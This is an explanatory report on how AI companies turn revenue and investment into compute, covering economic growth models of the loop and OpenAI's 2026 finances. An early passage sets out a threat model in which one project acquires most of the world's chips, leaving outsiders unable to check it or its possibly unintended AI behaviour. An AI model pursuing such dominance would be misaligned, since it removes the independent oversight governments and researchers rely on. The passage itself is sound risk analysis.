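# Using revenue from AI work to buy more computing power than rivals

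## How income from AI work turns into more chips

The compute feedback loop is a cycle in which an AI company sells the work of its models, spends part of the income on compute, and uses that compute to build and run better models, which then earn more. Compute means the capacity of operating AI chips, whether the company owns or rents them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) uses the name for a chain from better AI to more revenue, from revenue to compute, and from compute back to better AI. Companies describe their own business similarly. Friar (2026), chief financial officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation".

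Few dispute that customers' money pays for chips. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the effect within a single firm self-evident in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It is unclear how strong this feedback loop is, and whether it could run so much faster at one company than everywhere else that the company ended up with most of the world's compute.

Outsiders need compute to test a powerful model, repeat its maker's safety experiments, train a competing model or run automated defences against misuse. If one project bought most of the supply of chips, governments, rival companies and independent researchers could lose the means to check both the project and its AI, which might behave in ways its makers had not intended or noticed. The project could reach that position by continuing to buy chips, without breaking a law or seizing anything.

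No company is close to that position yet. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped frontier labs (companies or divisions that train the most capable models) probably had less than half between them.

### From a customer's payment to new capacity

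Customers pay in two main ways. Individuals can take out a fixed monthly subscription, while many businesses pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) gives the July 2026 price of GPT-5.6 Luna as 20 cents per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. If the model read ten million tokens and wrote one million, the job would cost $3.20. Income from token pricing rises with the amount of work, but a subscriber who doubles their use within the plan's limits pays the same fee while using more of the company's compute.

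The company pays salaries, marketing and other running costs out of this income, and it may also owe commissions to firms that resell its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, resell the models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how these cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. An AI company can spend whatever is left after these costs on compute.

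The company then divides its compute between running finished models for paying customers and developing new models, which includes experiments and training runs. The split varies a good deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use of Claude.

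Extra chips for serving customers bring in money almost at once if customers are waiting, while extra chips for development bring in nothing until a better model is on sale. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. In that situation, the company could raise this quarter's income by moving chips from research to serving customers, at the expense of its next model. If demand were ever satisfied, additional chips for serving would stand idle, and extra chips could raise income only by helping to develop better models.

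Better models can also lower the cost of running AI on existing hardware. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped its engineers cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. Such a saving leaves more money for compute and gets more paid work out of the chips already running, though rivals with capable models can presumably find similar savings.

### Renting and owning

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so when they "buy chips" they are mostly renting them from cloud companies. These include hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that own data centres and rent them out. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains that the labs get reserved chip capacity, networking and storage in such deals, but not the buildings. Google's and Meta's frontier labs, by contrast, sit inside parent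 companies with enormous fleets of chips, which they share with advertising systems, cloud customers and other uses.

Owning and renting chips show up differently in a company's accounts. An owner pays mostly at the start, through capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A renter has compute spending, which is the amount it pays in a given period to rent, lease, power and run chips. The same chip can count as a cloud company's capex and later as a lab's compute spending, so adding the two together counts it twice. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' AI capex at nearly $700 billion for 2026, but some of that pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than chips.

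The price of a data centre helps explain why Anthropic rents computing power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the capital cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Even if the company had paid no salaries or rent, that revenue would not have been enough to buy one such centre.

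Renting gives a lab only limited flexibility, however. To secure a large block of capacity, a lab usually signs a lease for several years or makes a purchase commitment, a binding promise to pay for future compute. It often has to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic's leases and purchase commitments came to about $895.4 billion, Mint reported, or about 27 times those nine months of revenue, although the payments fall due over many years and the company can cancel some of the contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would go bankrupt if growth came a year late, or if it was fivefold a year when the company had planned for tenfold, according to Hindustan Times.

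A lab therefore signs contracts for chips based on the income it expects, and outsiders will lend against those contracts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. Anthropic promised to lease racks of TPUs, AI chips that Google designed, for five years. A company that exists only for this deal borrowed from investors against that promise. It uses the loan to buy the racks as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the racks serve as collateral, and the chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to cover much of any remaining loss. Investors without Broadcom's guarantee asked for 8.5% interest, while most of those with it asked for 5.75%. The gap reflects more than doubt about Anthropic, because the investors without the guarantee are also repaid last.

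### What a company can afford next year

The budget side of the loop comes down to one identity:

compute affordable next year = (revenue − other costs + outside money) / price per unit

Other costs are all the company's costs except compute. Outside money is what the company raises from investors and lenders. Price per unit is the cost of using one unit of compute for a year.

A hypothetical firm rents 100 units of computing power at $1 each. It earns $150 and has $20 of other costs, so it can spend $130 on 130 units next year. If the price rises by 30%, the same $130 pays for only 100 units, and the firm doesn't grow even though it made a profit. If investors then add $65, the firm has $195, enough for 150 units at the higher price. It grows fastest with the investors' money, although its customers paid it the same amount in all three cases.

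The identity applies each year's price to the whole fleet, which is right for short rentals but wrong for long leases. If the firm had locked in its 100 units at $1 each, the price rise would affect only additional units. The spare $30 would buy 23 of them, for a total of 123. An early lease protects a company against rising prices but leaves it paying too much if prices fall.

If each unit still earns $1.50 and rents for $1 the following year, the 130 units bring in $195, and after the same $20 of other costs the firm can afford 175. Growth rises from 30% to about 35% because the fixed $20 is a smaller share of a bigger budget. But it can never reach 50% a year, since each dollar of rent brings in only $1.50. Better models that earn more per unit would raise that limit, as would cheaper chips or outside money. This assumes that customers want the extra work at the old price.

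It also depends on the firm's own purchases not affecting the price of chips. Cunningham and colleagues state this condition in their model of the economic loop, where a single AI company can afford more chips as it grows "without substantially altering factor prices" (the prices of what it buys). This is reasonable for a small buyer but not for a company on its way to acquiring most of the world's compute, because its own orders would push up the price more as it neared that goal.

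The choice of revenue measure matters in the identity. Recognised revenue is what a company books under accounting rules for what it delivered in a period. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, multiplied up to a year. If a company earns $1 million in January and grows by 10% a month, its run rate by December is about $34 million, but its recognised revenue for the year is only about $21 million. The run rate is a better guide to where the company is heading, but it overstates how much money the company had to spend that year. Companies also book sales through cloud platforms differently, which makes their revenue harder to compare. You and Bye point out that OpenAI books only its own share of these sales, while Anthropic books the full price. This difference doesn't distort the identity as long as the cloud company's fee is counted under other costs.

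A company can raise more money from outside than it earns in revenue. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. At the price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the new shares would raise more than its revenue for the previous nine months.

### Growing and gaining share

Four brakes act on the loop:

- Chip prices rise when buyers want more chips than factories can supply, so each dollar of income buys less compute.
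- Rivals bid for the same chips with income of their own, and some of them have large profits from older businesses.
- Investors and lenders finance competitors as well, so a company with little income today can buy against what it expects to earn.
- Months or years can pass between paying for chips and having them run useful work (the installation lag), and in that time rivals can catch up or demand can change.

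A company can get past all four and grow quickly but still lose compute share, which is its compute as a percentage of the world's. Its share rises only if its compute grows faster than the world's.

Comparing companies' computing power requires a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, the amount of compute that matches the peak speed of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Companies more often disclose gigawatts of capacity, the electrical power that their computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 2.2 million. The conversion depends on which chips the company uses and what its power figure includes. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI estimates that the true number of H100-equivalents could be up to about 30% lower. Newer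 chips also do more work per watt, so growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing power. In 2025, OpenAI's power capacity tripled while its computing power roughly quadrupled.

The world total is uncertain too. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in use if chips start running one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. OpenAI's share of the total is roughly 11% under the first assumption and 14% under the second.

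According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total computing power in use grows at that pace, the invented firm will lose share. Suppose the world starts with 1,000 units, of which the firm's 100 make up 10%. A year later the world has 2,500 units. The firm's 130 units are 5.2% of that, and the 150 it could afford with outside money are only 6%. To keep its 10% share, the firm needs 250 units, which cost $325 at the higher price. Its income covers $130, so investors would have to supply the other $195, three times what they put in before.

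If computing power becomes more expensive for every buyer equally, they all expand more slowly, and their shares of it don't necessarily change. But a price rise favours buyers who signed leases before it or have the most money to spend after it.

Small differences in growth rates compound over time. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, two leading labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's stock triples. Their joint share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out that other users hold much of the remaining capacity under long-term contracts and would have to give it up. The labs also could not keep up this pace for long, since a buyer that already has nearly all the chips can grow only as fast as factories make new ones.

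## Growth models of the loop from AI revenue to compute

A firm that earns $1.50 from every dollar of rented compute can grow for years, but its growth rate levels off below 50%. Growth keeps speeding up only if extra compute improves the firm's AI models enough to raise revenue per unit of compute. Several formal economic growth models include this link, and researchers use them to work out whether growth speeds up or slows down as the loop repeats.

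### From investment to compute and back

Tom Davidson developed an early model of this kind in his work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model, described in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023), assumes that AI capability rises continuously with training compute, the total computation used to train an AI model. As capability rises, AI can do more of the tasks that people do today. How suddenly this happens depends on what Davidson called the FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip). This is how much training compute has to grow between the point where AI starts to affect the economy significantly and the point where it can do every task.

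According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson forecasts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Epoch AI coded a web version of the model that lets readers enter their own inputs, and presented it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Epoch AI later reused the FLOP gap in *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. GATE covers the whole world economy and models how money becomes compute. At each moment, the world divides its output among consumption, AI hardware, research into better chips, research into better software, and other capital such as factories. These uses can't add up to more than total output, so the world can buy more compute only by consuming less, investing less in other things or producing more. AI raises output, and some of the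 extra output can go toward more compute.

Hardware spending buys chips, whose price falls as chip research advances. For small purchases, Epoch AI starts from a price of about $30,000 for an H100, or roughly a billion billion operations a year per dollar. Software research makes each operation more productive on every chip already running, whereas better chip designs help only with new purchases. A dollar of software research is therefore worth more to a buyer that already has more chips.

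The chips are then used both to train bigger models, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and to run more copies of finished models, which adds "digital workers" to the tasks AI can already do. The share of tasks AI can do rises by the same amount each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better software) grows tenfold. If the FLOP gap were four tenfold increases, for example, each one would automate another quarter of the tasks that only people could do at the start. Output grows more slowly than the number of digital workers because the tasks depend on one another, and those that still need people slow the rest.

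*GATE* includes three limits on compute. The most important for the loop is an adjustment cost, which makes fast expansion more expensive per chip than slow expansion. New chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, and they need specialised equipment that suppliers can't quickly make more of. Rearranged, the model's equation gives the average cost of new compute as a multiple of its ordinary price:

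cost multiple = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g)

Here g is the compute bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a sets how soon the extra costs begin, and χ sets how steeply they climb. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. If a is 0.5 and χ is 3, adding 10% to the world's compute in a year costs about 5% more per unit than the ordinary price. Doubling the stock in a year costs nearly 60% more per unit, and tripling it costs 2.3 times the ordinary price per unit.

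Chips also wear out or become obsolete, at about 30% a year in the model, so a buyer has to replace that share of its compute each year to keep its capacity constant. The last limit is the heat that computing gives off. Epoch AI sets this ceiling at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, roughly 300 million times the capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Even if compute kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would take about two decades to reach the ceiling.

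In Epoch AI's model, a single imaginary planner, rather than competing companies, decides what the whole world invests to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over time. Epoch AI chose this set-up to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, but it makes the model a poor guide to a race, because no rival bids for the planner's chips and no lender backs a competitor. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring. An optional setting removes that knowledge, and the planner then tends to invest less or later. Real AI companies sign multi-year leases without knowing what their next models will earn, so the basic version may overstate how readily companies turn income into compute.

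### Labour that money can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make a simpler argument that doesn't model chips or training runs. In ordinary growth models, an economy can invest in more machines but not in more workers, whose numbers depend on births and migration. Adding machines without people to use them soon adds little output. If output depends on labour and capital in the proportions they use (70% and 30%), doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 23%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it.

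AI that can do a worker's job would change this, since money could then buy labour as well. Economists call such an input accumulable. Erdil and Besiroglu describe its growth with an equation that comes to this in words:

yearly change in workers = output × share saved × share of savings spent on AI / cost of one AI worker − workers lost to wear

By one estimate, an AI worker costs about $15,000. This figure is a rough estimate of the human brain's computing speed divided by the amount of computing that a dollar buys in a year. At that cost, each billion dollars of investment adds about 67,000 workers. These workers produce more output, part of which pays for more workers.

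The economy then grows by more than 30% a year as long as it saves at least 20% of its output, which Western countries have managed in the past. The result is sensitive to the cost of a worker. If AI needed three times as much compute as the brain estimate suggests, the economy would have to save about 43% to grow this fast. The calculation also assumes that AI is as productive as an average American worker and that its software is as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu thought there was about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth on this scale before the end of the century. They saw regulation as a serious obstacle, along with inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land and energy.

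They also tested the installation lag, one of the things that slow the loop. When they spread the effect of each investment over several years, the predicted growth rate fell only slightly. An economy loses little if all its new workers arrive late, but the model doesn't include rivals who could use the delay to catch up.

Growth in this version is fast, at 30% a year, but it doesn't speed up, because doubling the inputs only doubles the output. To accelerate, the economy also has to invest in better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then speeds up if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first measures how strongly research spending improves technology, and they use a value of 0.32 from American data. The second measures how strongly output responds when all the physical inputs grow together, so it has to exceed 0.68. That requirement is modest, since at 0.68 doubling every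 machine and worker would raise output by only 60%.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed this literature in *Economic growth under transformative AI* and found the effect of automating production to be robust. If machines can make more machines, growth rises dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own. This is some reason to take the loop through income and hardware as seriously as the better-known idea of AI that improves its own software.

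### Three loops that have to add up to one

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the two routes in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model the economy as a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. The model also includes the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome that tendency. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could do that, but the result suggests that a little automation outside software can matter a great deal.

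Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to the inputs that an AI company buys. They test for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers. The test uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. For example, if revenue rises by 0.5% when AI capability rises by 1%, the elasticity of revenue to capability is 0.5.

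The table lists the elasticities in the test, with assumed, illustrative values. Algorithmic efficiency here is the inverse of the training compute a company needs to reach a given capability, so halving that compute doubles the efficiency.

| Symbol | What changes | In response to 1% more | Assumed elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Existing algorithmic efficiency (self-feedback) | 0.2 |
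| r | Pace of algorithmic improvement | AI capability | 1.2 |
| e | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Compute for research experiments | 0.4 together with k |
| k | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Compute for running AI that does research | 0.4 together with e |
| a | AI capability | Algorithmic efficiency | 0.4 |
| t | AI capability | Training compute | 0.4 |
| d | AI capability | Data | 0.1 |
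| y | Revenue | AI capability | 0.5, then 0.7 |

Acceleration is self-sustaining when

r × a / (1 − s) + y × (t + d) + y × a × (e + k) / (1 − s) > 1

The first term is the algorithm loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. For the percentage growth rate to stay steady, the pace of improvement must rise by 1% whenever efficiency rises by 1%. Self-feedback raises the pace by 0.2%, which leaves a shortfall of 0.8%. More capable AI raises it by another 0.48% (1.2 × 0.4), which covers 60% of the shortfall, so the first term is 0.6. Without money from customers, the rest of the shortfall would remain and the growth rate would gradually fall.

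The second term is the indirect economic loop. More capable AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for training compute and data, and these raise capability again. This can happen without new algorithms. With a revenue elasticity of 0.5, the term is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

The third term is the direct economic loop, in which revenue pays for research compute. This compute is used to run experiments and AI systems that do research themselves. The term equals 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.1.

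The three terms add up to 0.95, so growth slows a little as the loop repeats. With a revenue elasticity of 0.7, the economic terms rise to 0.35 and 0.14, and the sum is 1.09. Growth then speeds up by itself, although the technology has not changed. The switch from slowing to accelerating growth happens at a revenue elasticity of about 0.57. The two cases would probably be hard to tell apart for the first few years, because growth is close to steady when the sum is near one.

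The elasticities can also change as the company grows. For example, k may fall as spending rises. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by the research organisation METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of the small language model NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could keep making training faster at about $2,500 for each further 1%. If agents generally run out of ideas this early, extra revenue will buy little research from them. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which it would be unlikely to allow if the returns were poor.

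### Buying compute one for one

The two economic terms depend on the strong assumption that a 1% rise in revenue adds 1% to the compute and data a company buys. Cunningham and colleagues take this assumption from economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, in which an economy always invests the same share of its output.

A company can beat this ratio for a while if its other costs are fixed or investors add money. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of what the labs spend comes from investors who expect future revenue. They suggest that y could stand for the company's whole budget, which would include both the extra sales and the extra money it can raise when its AI improves. Investor money makes the loop stronger but less dependable, because investors can change their minds even if the AI keeps getting better.

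Rising chip prices weaken the loop. The test can use either a country's GDP or one firm's revenue as output, but it applies to a single firm only while that firm's purchases barely affect chip prices. In the example with a revenue elasticity of 0.7, suppose prices rise so that a 1% increase in revenue buys only 0.5% more new compute and data. The economic terms halve, and the sum falls from 1.09 to about 0.85. To keep the sum above one, each 1% increase in revenue must buy at least 0.82% more new compute and data.

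The adjustment costs in *GATE* suggest when a buyer would fall short of that threshold. With the same assumed values as before (a of 0.5 and χ of 3), a buyer who adds 10% to its stock of compute in a year gets about 0.95% more new compute for each extra 1% of spending, while one who doubles its stock gets only 0.70%. If data purchases respond in the same way, the sum drops below one once the stock grows by more than about 50% a year. Acceleration of this kind would eventually stop, because faster growth makes the next chips more expensive.

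These costs apply to the world as a whole, so they would hold back a single lab only once it accounted for a large share of all chip purchases. The compute shortage of 2026 offers some evidence of how much purchases move prices in practice.

A company may also be unable to turn money into compute because it has nowhere to put the chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

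Nobody has a reliable estimate of the revenue elasticity either. For a whole economy, it appears to be small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. The elasticity looks much larger for AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But that growth also reflects more chips, more sales staff and adoption by customers who were slow to try AI at first, and the elasticity should include only the part due to better models.

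A company's revenue also depends on what its rivals offer. If one lab improves its model and its rivals don't, it can win their customers or charge more. If they all improve together, competition may push prices down and leave most of the benefit with customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI chatbots are already worth much more to consumers than the companies earn from them. A lab's revenue elasticity could therefore be much higher when it has a clear lead than when its rivals' models are nearly as good.

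If two labs have the same elasticities, and these sum to more than one, both accelerate and neither gains on the other. A sum above one is therefore not evidence that a single company would outgrow the rest.

### The estimate for the algorithm loop

Cunningham and colleagues put real numbers only into the algorithm loop. They left out the economic loops partly for simplicity and partly because they expect them to be slower. Including them would have required estimating five more elasticities, which they list as future work.

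They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Past models trained with ten times as much compute scored about 15 points higher, and they assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect. They also assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so that a given percentage increase in research effort brings an equal percentage gain in efficiency. They calculate that the algorithm loop sustains acceleration by itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

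The actual return seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. For the return to be 15% a point, the engineers would have had to report a roughly tenfold gain.

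Even 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would come to only about 4% a point. The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a return of 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising lately. The calibration is reasonable but not strong evidence that the algorithm loop has been too weak to sustain acceleration alone.

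It also gives a rough idea of how much the economic loops would have to contribute. A return of 9% against a threshold of 15% puts the algorithm term at about 0.6, the value assumed in the example, so the economic loops would need to supply the remaining 0.4. The indirect loop could do this alone if training compute raises the ECI as strongly as the calibration assumes, each extra ECI point raises a company's revenue by a little over 6%, and compute purchases rise one for one with revenue. Cunningham and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it is at least as uncertain as their figures. But 6% isn't unrealistic for companies whose revenue triples in a year, so the economic loops could plausibly decide the outcome.

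Slower loops aren't necessarily weaker, because the test shows whether growth speeds up, not how long each round takes. In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the research group Forethought estimates the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for the software loop by itself, about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more chips. These odds are judgements backed by qualitative arguments, but they suggest that the loops most dependent on physical investment could be the most powerful once they get going.

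The algorithm loop may not run for long without the others, either. Researchers have found in some studies that recent algorithmic progress has helped mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Doubling efficiency alone leaves it at 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling compute as well raises it to 400. If progress worked this way, a lab with a fixed number of chips would soon stop improving, however good its automated researchers were. Cunningham and colleagues are not sure that progress does depend on compute like this. Labs have had growing amounts of compute, so they may have looked for algorithms that work well with more of it, and researchers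 with a fixed supply might find others that need less.

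## How OpenAI bought compute ahead of its revenue

OpenAI has usually committed to compute based on revenue it expected to earn, while investors and lenders made up the shortfall. In most growth models of the loop, the order is reversed, and a company earns income before spending it on more chips. OpenAI's history is therefore a good test of how much a company's current income matters in a race for chips.

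### Whether compute brings in revenue

In January 2026 Friar compared OpenAI's power capacity with its annualised revenue (also called the run rate) for three years. The table adds Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power behind each capacity figure, and the resulting ratios.

| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
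|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | about $19,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | about $16,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | over $20 billion | about $11 billion | about $12,000 |

Friar wrote that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". The match is close when compute is measured in gigawatts, though she rounded the figures heavily. The 0.2 gigawatts she gave for 2023 could mean 0.15 to 0.25, so revenue per gigawatt that year could have been between $8 billion and about $13 billion. The match is weaker when compute is measured in H100-equivalents, because revenue per H100-equivalent fell by more than a third in two years. The drop isn't necessarily bad for OpenAI, since newer chips also cost less for the same computing power.

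Even if revenue tracked compute perfectly, that would not show that compute causes revenue. Friar says customers were waiting and more compute would have brought them in sooner. But the same numbers would appear if investors and cloud companies supplied more compute because revenue was rising, or if better models attracted customers and investors at the same time. OpenAI also orders compute based on forecast sales. If the forecast is accurate, compute and revenue will rise together even if an extra gigawatt would have earned nothing.

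Much of the compute doesn't earn money directly, either. About half of it went to research and training in 2025, and only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it in the third quarter of 2026. Price cuts further weaken the link between compute use and revenue. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, so it had to sell five times as many of that model's tokens to earn the same revenue.

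A data centre that opened unexpectedly late would be a better test. If a shortage of compute was limiting sales, revenue should fall short of the forecast by roughly what that centre would have earned. Nobody has published such a comparison for OpenAI.

The closest thing to a test came in autumn 2026. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that sales surged after GPT-6 launched in September and then stalled for two months, largely because customers were unimpressed by its successor, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's compute was probably still growing in those months, since outside analysts had forecast five to six gigawatts by the end of the year. This suggests that compute limits OpenAI's revenue when its models are popular, but extra compute does little for sales when they aren't.

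### Fifty billion dollars or seventy

Press reports in autumn 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue at both $50 billion and $70 billion. The figures differ mostly because they were calculated for different dates and by different methods.

| Date of report | Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| August | over $40 billion | Run rate in mid-August, including some partner sales that no longer earned OpenAI money |
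| 29 September | nearly $70 billion | An estimate adjusted for comparison with Anthropic |
| 8 October | close to $50 billion | OpenAI's own count at the end of September |
| 9 and 19 October | $70 billion | OpenAI's forecast for the end of December |
| Early December | $50 billion | OpenAI's own count at the end of November |

The news site Axios published the September figure. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, citing people familiar with the company's finances. Nine days later, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion was a "grossed up" number. Investors had wanted a figure that, like Anthropic's, counted the full price of sales through partners.

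Other accounts point to a simpler mistake. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that Friar told investors the run rate had grown by 70% between the end of June and the end of September, and that one unnamed investor based an estimate on this. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors applied the 70% to the $40 billion figure from August, which gives the $68 billion that CNBC had reported. But the $40 billion figure was from mid-August, when roughly half of the quarter's growth had presumably already happened, so the calculation counted that growth twice.

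The two explanations are compatible, because the August figure also included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April under a revised agreement. But the wrong starting date probably accounts for much of the gap. If the run rate grew steadily by 70% over the quarter and ended at $50 billion, the quarter's revenue would have been about $9.7 billion, close to the $10 billion given in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If the run rate had ended at $70 billion, revenue would have been nearly $14 billion.

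In October, OpenAI gave investors the $70 billion figure as a forecast for year-end and said its run rate had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*. At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* calculates that this outlook was about $62 billion, less than the forecast given to investors. OpenAI may have lowered its expectations in the meantime, or the internal figure may have been for a date before the end of December. Reaching $70 billion on time would have required 40% growth in one month.

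### A compute bill larger than the income

According to press reports, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* had put the expected bill at over $15 billion, about three times the 2024 bill. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion to $21.4 billion during 2025, with the year-end figure taken from The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. Steady growth between those figures would have brought in about $12 billion over the year, so compute alone probably cost OpenAI a third more than its customers paid.

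Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its revenue for the year will probably be around $35 billion. The run rate of $25 billion at the end of February suggests about $6 billion for the first quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, about 50% more than the second quarter's, which puts the second quarter at close to $6.7 billion. A flat $50 billion run rate would add $12.5 billion in the fourth. On these figures, compute spending exceeds revenue by $15 billion, not counting salaries.

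The total shortfall is much larger. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report in The Information cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Cash burn is the cash a company spends beyond what its business brings in. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported an expected loss of $17 billion for the year. A loss differs from cash burn, since paying staff in shares adds to a loss without using cash. But the outlook clearly got worse, because operating losses in the second and third quarters alone came to $21 billion.

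If OpenAI takes in $35 billion and burns $45 billion in a year, it spends about $80 billion. Subtracting the $50 billion for compute leaves $30 billion of other costs. If revenue covers the other costs first, only about $5 billion is left for compute, a tenth of OpenAI's planned compute spending. This probably overstates its dependence on investors, because some of the $30 billion may be for equipment or deposits on future compute.

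OpenAI's spending plans for the rest of the decade have also grown. Early in 2026 it was aiming for about $600 billion of total spending through 2030. By December its computing commitments alone totaled about $750 billion through the end of the decade. If that sum covers 2026 to 2030 and starts with this year's $50 billion, payments would have to rise about 57% a year, reaching roughly $300 billion in 2030. Even if revenue grew just as fast from $35 billion, compute would cost about $225 billion more than OpenAI took in over the five years. Other costs would add to the cash burn.

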